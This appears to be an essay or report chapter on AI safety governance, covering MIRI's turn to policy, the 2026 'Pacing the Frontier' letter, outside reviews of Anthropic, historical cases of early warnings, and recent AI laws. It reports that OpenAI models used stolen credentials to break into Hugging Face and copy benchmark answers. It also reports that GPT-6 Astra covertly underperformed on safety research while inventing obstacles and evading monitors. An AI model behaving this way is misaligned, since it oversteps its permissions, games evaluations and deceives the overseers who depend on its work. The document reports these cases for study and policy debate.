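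MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn the median MIRI researcher thought AGI was nine years away. Meanwhile, politics looked less hopeless. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking everyone present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

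MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later. A halt needs nearly every country with large data centres to cooperate, so Yudkowsky had moved from the easiest kind of plan in his chapter to something close to the one he had called unworkable. This was not necessarily inconsistent, because MIRI still considered political success very unlikely but thought every alternative was even less likely to work.

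MIRI's failure is weaker evidence against small groups than it might seem. MIRI worked on unusually abstract mathematics and alternatives to mainstream machine learning, while other small groups ran experiments on real models. Because MIRI published so little, outsiders can't easily tell whether its ideas were bad or just unfinished. One colleague disagreed with the new priorities and thought MIRI could contribute more through technical research that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards. A reader of the announcement feared MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical work.

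Even after a complete technical success, MIRI would still have had to persuade every leading company to use its method.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society might need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks, but that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

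By the end of the first day, the list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and were not mainly junior staff or safety researchers. Ball, who had opposed most early regulation, signed too, after joining OpenAI. By early August the total was 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company (Willison, 2026).

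The signers asked for preparation, not for anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that many of them didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party checking that everybody complied. That explains how Ball could sign without changing his mind about regulation.

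Suppose two companies would both prefer a year of careful work to a year of racing. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. A safety team can't change these incentives, however conscientious or clever it is. Changing them takes somebody who can hold all the companies to the same rules and check whether they comply. Private agreements between companies might help, but they can run into competition law, and they don't bind a company that refuses to join.

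There are reasons to be cautious about the statement. Nearly half of the first day's signers worked at Anthropic, though Google employs far more people, so the list is a poor sample of the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so this was not a revolt by staff against management. Leading companies may also like a system of pacing that keeps them in the lead. But a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would hardly have asked for government tools to slow its own most valuable research.

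Politicians took up the subject quickly. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the petition a week later and called for mandatory rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a warning shot.

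### Can companies judge their own safety?

The statement came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan's account shows that the company monitored its tests poorly. The models used stolen credentials to copy the answers to the hacking benchmark they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

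OpenAI then had to decide how serious the incident was. Under its safety policy, the company has promised to pause development if risk reaches the highest level, "critical", until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have reached that level, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Nolan wrote. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. That may have been the right response, but OpenAI was deciding whether its own rule required a pause when it would bear the cost of one.

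Companies can also break promises to fund safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It broke up the team less than a year later, after both leaders left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received its share. One of those leaders, Jan Leike, now works at Anthropic and signed "Pacing the Frontier".

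Anthropic has changed its promises too. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to stop if it couldn't keep the risks of a new model low enough. In February 2026, a new version dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes the new version as a plan of action that Anthropic can alter at any time. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. This is candid, and it amounts to conceding that one careful company can't make AI development safe while its rivals keep going.

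The new policy includes regular public reports on risk, and Anthropic has let METR examine them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned the report for February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, a reason that won't last as models improve, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",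 and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed any part of their text or stopped them from publishing it, but it did neither and asked only for minor changes. That makes this review credible, but another company could use the same terms to suppress criticism.

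METR had much better access for its November assessment. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered to METR's findings.

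In September, Amodei promised to go further by giving outside evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access to the company. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and could report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and it discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of these companies, which would probably require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

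METR's published reviews are good evidence that it isn't too friendly to the companies, since a captured auditor would be unlikely to have written them. They don't make up for its lack of authority. A bank supervisor can impose penalties, and the bank can't dismiss it after a bad report. METR can only publish, and so far only when the companies give it access. It has shown that several will do so at the same time, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies.

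### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic is the best test of whether a small group inside the industry can make AI safer, because people worried about safety founded it. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, in The Next Web, reports that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers also pointed to the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

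Amodei had answered similar criticism the month before, in an exchange covered in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had listed reasons to doubt the company, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions: Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, delayed the release of its Mythos model, backed export controls, and refused to sell to companies based in China.

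Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, which is a reason to prefer it to a company that never does. Calvin's is about where Anthropic is heading, and delaying one model doesn't change that. Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place," one of the remarks Calvin objected to. The company may be right that a leading laboratory learns more and has more influence. But a company that believes this has a reason to keep up with its rivals however dangerous the race becomes, so its good intentions are a poor substitute for rules that apply to everyone.

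Rules can't replace good intentions inside a company. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in protest. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi) quotes him as saying that the companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. An inspector sees only part of what goes on in a laboratory, and depends on staff who notice problems and are willing to report them.

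### When AI does the safety research

Governments might not need to enlarge a field of about 1,100 people if companies could assign millions of automated researchers to alignment. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is the most direct evidence so far that relying on automated researchers could go wrong.

Staff at OpenAI had seen GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while doing some safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched programming tasks and varied only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research, and about 16% when it was making AI more capable. It didn't tell anyone it was doing worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

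The drop went along with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of them. The company's monitors mostly missed the problem. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

A gap of six percentage points on one set of tasks in one model shows that a company could be getting much less safety research than it believed, though it doesn't show that AI can't do alignment research. Completing 10% of the items instead of 16% means losing more than a third of the output. A small group that relied on such a model might not notice, particularly if it lacked the staff to run matched comparisons and the model's results looked reasonable.

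OpenAI deserves credit for looking for the problem and for publishing an embarrassing result that no known law required it to reveal. Other developers can now run the same comparison. But nobody outside the company could have discovered the gap between safety work and other work in its internal use of the model, and the next company to find such a gap might not disclose it. This is a good reason to publicly fund independent tests and to give the testers access to models that companies use internally.

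### Governments keep secrets too

Moving research from small groups to government supervision doesn't necessarily make it public. In December 2026, news came out that the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects American government communications, had been dealing privately with AI companies for months.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to the article, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. The NSA also wanted to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to an earlier New York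 Times report. One fear was that China might steal the results.

It is unclear whether all the companies paused. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the work but announced no pause.

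Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for MIRI, because a method for breaking encryption has an obvious harmful use, while MIRI was guarding against uses that nobody could yet describe. The public also got what it most needed, since the NSA issued a warning and told organisations how to move to the newer standards without explaining the attack. This fits Bostrom's view that sharing protective measures is safer than sharing capabilities. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed with careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

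The episode also shows the value of government expertise. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an unexpected crisis in encryption. The NSA had those people because the government had funded them for decades for other reasons. No American agency has comparable experience in alignment.

The NSA's role goes beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

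Officials in this system may be making good decisions, but outsiders can't check. Courts and legislators can't easily challenge a standard they haven't seen, and companies can't prepare to meet it. Secrecy could do particular harm in alignment research. If one company discovered that its models were evading oversight and the government classified the finding, other developers would go on trusting similar models of their own.

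## What happened when people warned early of other dangers?

In 1939 a few physicists had to choose whether to publish a dangerous discovery, keep it secret or take it to the government. AI companies faced a similar choice when their models found weaknesses in encryption. Katja Grace studied the physicists' case for MIRI in 2015, along with a 1975 conference on genetic research, to find out whether early action against a new danger had worked. The table compares these two cases with three others.

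| Danger | Early warning | Who heard it | What governments did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1934, 11 years before the first bomb | British officials and physicists, then President Roosevelt in 1939 | Britain kept a patent secret; the United States set up a committee and later built the bomb | Two destroyed cities, a failed plan for international control and an arms race |
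| Recombinant DNA | 1973–74, about experiments that were already possible | Other biologists and the US National Academy of Sciences | The main US funder made safety guidelines a condition of its grants | The danger proved close to non-existent |
| Ozone loss | 1974, 11 years before scientists reported a hole over Antarctica | The public, Congress and chemical companies | The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978; a treaty followed in 1987 | The ozone layer is slowly recovering |
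| Asteroids | 1980, with no large impact known to be coming | Astronomers, then Congress | NASA began a systematic search in 1998 | Astronomers found over 90% of the largest nearby asteroids |
| Climate change | 1965, decades before the worst harm | President Johnson | Governments paid for research and signed a treaty in 1992 | Yearly emissions more than tripled |

### Szilard and the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it the next year. He asked the British government to keep the patent secret because the idea might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted in 1936. Szilard also wanted physicists in a few friendly countries to share dangerous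 results only with one another. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes a 1935 letter in which Szilard feared that action would seem "premature" until it was "too late to take any action."

Szilard was right about the bomb, but the people who ignored him in 1934 acted reasonably. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that Szilard's patent describes neither a bomb nor a reactor that would have worked. It relied on particles that nobody had shown to exist, and Szilard didn't know which element could sustain the reaction. An official who believed him would have had nothing to regulate. Even a research grant could have backfired, since a systematic search of the elements might have revealed nuclear fission several years earlier, to Germany as well as Britain.

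Scientists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, and Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, saw at once what it could mean. He took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. People disagree about superintelligence in much the same way.

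By early April 1939, Szilard and his friends had persuaded several American laboratories, leading British physicists and the editor of the main American physics journal to support a plan to withhold sensitive papers. The French team under Frédéric Joliot refused. They thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all, doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. An inaccurate press report had also given them the impression that Americans had already published the main result.

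French physicists published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research. Szilard's plan to keep such results secret had needed everyone's cooperation, which is why Yudkowsky would later have called it unworkable.

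Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940, Fermi reluctantly held back his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. That summer, a committee of American physicists began screening all papers on fission before publication. The government took no part, as an admiral had told Szilard that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

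MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German nuclear project. This may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind the United States for unrelated reasons.

Szilard's appeal to the US government is more famous than his secrecy campaign, but it may have mattered less. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that a powerful bomb might be possible. They got some details wrong, such as thinking the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft (Library of Congress, 2020). Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which did very little.

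Wellerstein (2014) argues in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by early 1941 the committee had not convinced the government's leading science administrators that a bomb was worth building. The push to build one came from Britain, whose own committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. The Nuclear Museum disagrees and calls the letter vital. Wellerstein's account fits the timing better, since more than two years passed between the letter and a serious effort to build a bomb. The letter, which gave no estimate of the work involved, led to a committee, but the weapons programme resulted from a technical report that a bomb was feasible.

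Szilard helped draw the US government's attention to the atomic bomb, but that gave him no say in how it used the weapon. He wanted the United States to have the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, but the German programme never came close. After Germany surrendered, he organised a petition asking President Truman to consider the moral questions raised by using the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, did all he could to keep the petition from reaching Truman.

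### The plan to give up the bomb

For a short time after Hiroshima, ideas that would once have sounded absurd became official policy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a March 1946 report by advisers to the US State Department. The report proposed that a United Nations agency own every uranium mine and run every nuclear facility with military uses. The agency would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

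Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. His version began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, so the United States could have learned what it wanted to know and then withdrawn before giving up anything important. The Soviet counterproposal would have required countries to destroy all their atomic bombs within three months, and only the United States had any. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

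Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that Stalin considered essential to Soviet security. Stalin had also decided to build a bomb, and many American officials didn't want to give theirs up. They expected to keep their monopoly for many years, partly because Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

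Starting earlier might not have helped. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin negotiations before the bomb existed. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists reached agreement far more easily in the 1970s. In 1972, Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford made recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, by joining DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to insert the result into living bacteria but put this off after another scientist warned that it might be dangerous. The following year, new methods made such experiments much easier.

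In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on some of this research. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone observed it, including scientists who disagreed with it. In February 1975, researchers from around the world met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in the United States, then required its grant-holders to follow the guidelines. Companies followed them voluntarily.

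The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this at the time. The pause delayed some promising experiments, but the guidelines improved general safety in laboratories, where many newcomers had no training in handling microbes. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in.

The scientists had selfish reasons to be careful. Many wanted to regulate themselves before the government did. On the last night of the conference, a law professor explained who might be liable if the research hurt anyone. This frightened the audience and helped produce recommendations the next day. Capron, a participant, told Michigan Public (2025) that the organisers had called the meeting because of the dangers, but people were mostly excited about doing the work. Robert Pollack, who had raised the first objection to Berg's experiment, admitted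 that he would probably have explained the danger away if his own research had been at stake.

Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that scientists would stop if a danger were real and stopping required large sacrifices. Grace is also unsure how well the guidelines would have worked. Suppose dangerous organisms escaped about once a month, and the precautions halved the rate. If the organisms caused brief stomach aches, people would have half as many. If the first escape ended civilisation, the precautions would delay that by only about a month. Partial safeguards against an AI that could permanently escape human control have the same weakness.

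The biologists also faced an easier problem than AI researchers did for most of their field's history. Grace found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers 15 or more years away. The conference shows that a profession can act quickly on an immediate danger before anyone has been harmed, but it is weak evidence about whether that profession would act decades in advance.

Some local politicians were less willing to leave the matter to scientists. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Scheffler (2025) notes that Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, so the local rules can't have done the industry much lasting harm.

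### Ozone, asteroids and climate

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when the damage was still a prediction. Concern then faded. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to 2–4%. The next year, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which none of the models had predicted.

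Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, little more than two years after the British report. They could move quickly partly because they had been discussing controls for years and had signed a framework treaty two months before the report. The protocol at first required only that CFC use be halved over about a decade, but governments tightened it repeatedly as the science improved. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. This is the best precedent for preparing before the evidence is conclusive and then acting when it arrives.

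Searching for dangerous asteroids was a cheaper precaution. In 1980, scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, which made people take the danger of another impact more seriously. Congress asked NASA to study the problem in 1990. After a comet hit Jupiter in 1994 and left scars as large as the Earth, politicians were more willing to pay for a search. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It met that target about two years late, having spent only around $4 million a year for much of that time.

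None of the large asteroids found so far threatens the Earth in the next century, so the search made the danger look smaller and left the government less alarmed. In 2005 Congress also told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids more than 140 metres wide by 2020, but did not provide enough money. NASA had found fewer than half of them by the deadline.

Climate change shows how little a warning can achieve when acting on it is expensive. President Johnson's science advisers told him in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000. Governments spent the next decades improving the evidence and set up an international scientific panel in 1988. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have more than tripled since 1965.

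Governments therefore had good information long before they imposed serious limits. Those who expect monitoring of AI to lead to timely action have to explain why AI would be different. Early support for technology did more than early information. Several governments subsidised solar power when it was too expensive to compete, and the price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. That made it much easier to cut emissions without giving up electricity. Safety methods that cost AI developers little could have a similar effect.

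### Britain's red flags

The most famous case of excessive early regulation is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of heavy steam engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses, and the rules were not absurd for those machines.

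The law became a problem when the technology changed. In 1878, Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag but still made someone walk in front of each vehicle. German inventors built the first practical petrol cars in the mid-1880s, and in Britain these much lighter vehicles fell under the same law. Parliament didn't exempt them until 1896. By then French companies had been selling cars for about five years, and British manufacturers were only just starting.

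Nobody can reliably estimate the cost. The law probably delayed the British car industry by several years, though good railways and cautious investors may also have held it back. The loss wasn't permanent. By 1913 Britain was making about 34,000 motor vehicles a year, compared with 45,000 in France.

The Act supports Ball's worry about path dependence, because a law written for one kind of machine later restricted another kind for a decade. Asilomar's guidelines were also stricter than they needed to be, but they did much less damage because the NIH could loosen them without a new law. The contrast supports Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to reverse.

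### How well the comparisons fit AI

People who want international cooperation would most like to repeat what happened with ozone, but several things made that problem easier to solve. Scientists could measure the damage directly. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and affordable substitutes existed or could soon be developed. No country could gain a military advantage by destroying the ozone layer.

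Superintelligence risk is harder to measure than some earlier dangers. In 1939, physicists established within a few months that fission releases more than one neutron, as a chain reaction requires. The nearest equivalent for an intelligence explosion is whether the returns to research effort are above 1, and the best estimates still fall on both sides of 1. Governments can track what AI systems do, but they can't forecast AI development the way astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be in 50 years.

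Specialised AI could provide some of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, such as new medicines, without being able to run a company or plan a war. It wouldn't be a substitute for anyone who wants superintelligence in order to beat a rival. In this respect, AI is more like fossil fuels than CFCs, because companies and governments would have to give up something valuable.

Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they depend on scarce chips and huge data centres. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that international rules like those for nuclear technology could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering might be a better model for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. Today's AI belongs partly to both groups,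 because the leading systems are expensive but free models follow within months. The number of companies and countries with advanced AI could therefore rise quickly.

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in what a country might gain by getting ahead of its rivals. In one respect AI may be worse. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on controlling nuclear weapons even though they had just seen two cities destroyed. Negotiators on AI may have to act without such a clear demonstration of the danger.

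AI also differs from these cases because commercial interests are already involved. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, and few companies had a stake in recombinant DNA in 1975. According to Grace, Berg thinks people later lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of making money, and he advises scientists to find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved.

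In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) conclude from such differences that the nuclear comparison does more harm than good, raising false hopes and distracting from practical rules for particular uses of AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and defends the practice. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it is also worth knowing why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

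Hatz has the stronger argument, as long as nobody copies the policies directly. For example, Soviet spies learned many of the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its tight security. Ord concluded that a leading AI developer can't count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it does last-minute safety research. That conclusion requires only that rivals want the secret, even if AI differs from a bomb in other ways. Ord (2022) recommends treating the bomb's history like the account of someone who has travelled "in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

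### The warnings nobody remembers

All these comparisons are biased, because people are more likely to remember warnings about dangers that proved real. Historians write about Szilard because someone built the bomb. If fission had released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, few people would remember his warning.

Suppose experts give 100 early warnings about new technologies, and 20 prove right. Suppose also that people later remember 15 of the correct warnings but only 5 of the 80 false ones. Three quarters of the warnings they remember were right, compared with a fifth of all the warnings. A government that judged the next warning by the ones people remember would greatly overestimate the chance that it was right.

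The success of early action is just as hard to judge. AI Impacts looked for past efforts resembling work on AI risk, in which people acted at least 15 years ahead on a new and complicated danger that most leading scientists weren't worried about. It found few good examples, nearly all connected with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts points out that a shortage of successes could mean either that such efforts usually fail or that hardly anyone attempts them. Only frequent failure would be a reason for pessimism about AI.

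People who give warnings can also be judged unfairly, because a danger may look imaginary after a precaution prevents it. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might have failed at the start of the year 2000. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented them or were mostly unnecessary. This didn't happen with ozone, because the damage became visible before the treaty stopped it from getting much worse.

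A fairer test would start with every danger that a scientific academy or government panel warned about in, say, 1975, and follow each one to the present, including those that never materialized. It would show much more reliably how often early warnings are right and how much is lost by acting on the false ones. Even that test could not include human extinction, the outcome that worries people most about superintelligence, because nobody would be left to record the ignored warning.

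## What have governments done so far, and did it help?

Governments began to act on the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, so there are now three years of results to judge. Their actions range from laws with heavy fines to speeches that contain no commitments.

### Bletchley and the first institutes

In October 2023, a week before hosting the first international AI safety summit, the British government published a paper on the risks. It found too little evidence to rule out a threat to human existence from future AI, though government scientists thought this "highly unlikely", according to City AM's *No10*. In 2016, the Obama White House had concluded that such worries should barely affect policy.

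Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that 28 nations at the Bletchley Park summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the biggest threats from AI. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give governments deeper access to their models for testing. None of this was binding. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that Britain should not rush to regulate AI before fully understanding it.

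Critics thought this was too little. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* quotes Clara Maguire, who ran a journalism nonprofit, as saying that companies reporting on their own voluntary commitments "is not how regulation works". Carsten Jung, an economist at the think tank IPPR, said governments were "helplessly behind" in their ability to track the risks.

Britain did something about Jung's complaint by founding its AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two main reasons: companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and only a government could run tests that required very sensitive national security knowledge. The United States set up its own institute at about the same time.

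The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced another voluntary commitment, in which sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. This mattered in 2025, because California and the European Union could write rules requiring documents that most of the leading companies already had. By then the summits had lost momentum, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025.

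### The American order and its repeal

Two days before Bletchley, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Officials could not use the order to block a model. In 2024, the new US institute reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

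President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute continued as CAISI, but the government lost its legal right to the companies' test results. That July the administration published its AI Action Plan. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* told businesses to expect the administration to use every tool it had to keep government from slowing AI down.

In June 2026, seventeen months after giving up a right to information, the administration partly reversed itself. Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. The old order might not have changed what happened in those months, since the companies kept sharing some models anyway, but it would have given officials a regular supply of test results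 and a reason to keep staff who could interpret them.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than any American law in force today. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, be able to shut their models down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

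Newsom then asked experts for advice, and their report shaped SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto. SB 53 dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but kept the disclosure requirements. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model helping someone make weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

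New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The bill the legislature passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the prohibition.

In Europe, the AI Act is binding and the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which Meta must still obey.

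| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations, with most duties limited to companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same | Over 10^25 training operations, plus others the European Commission names |
| Main duty | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
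| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
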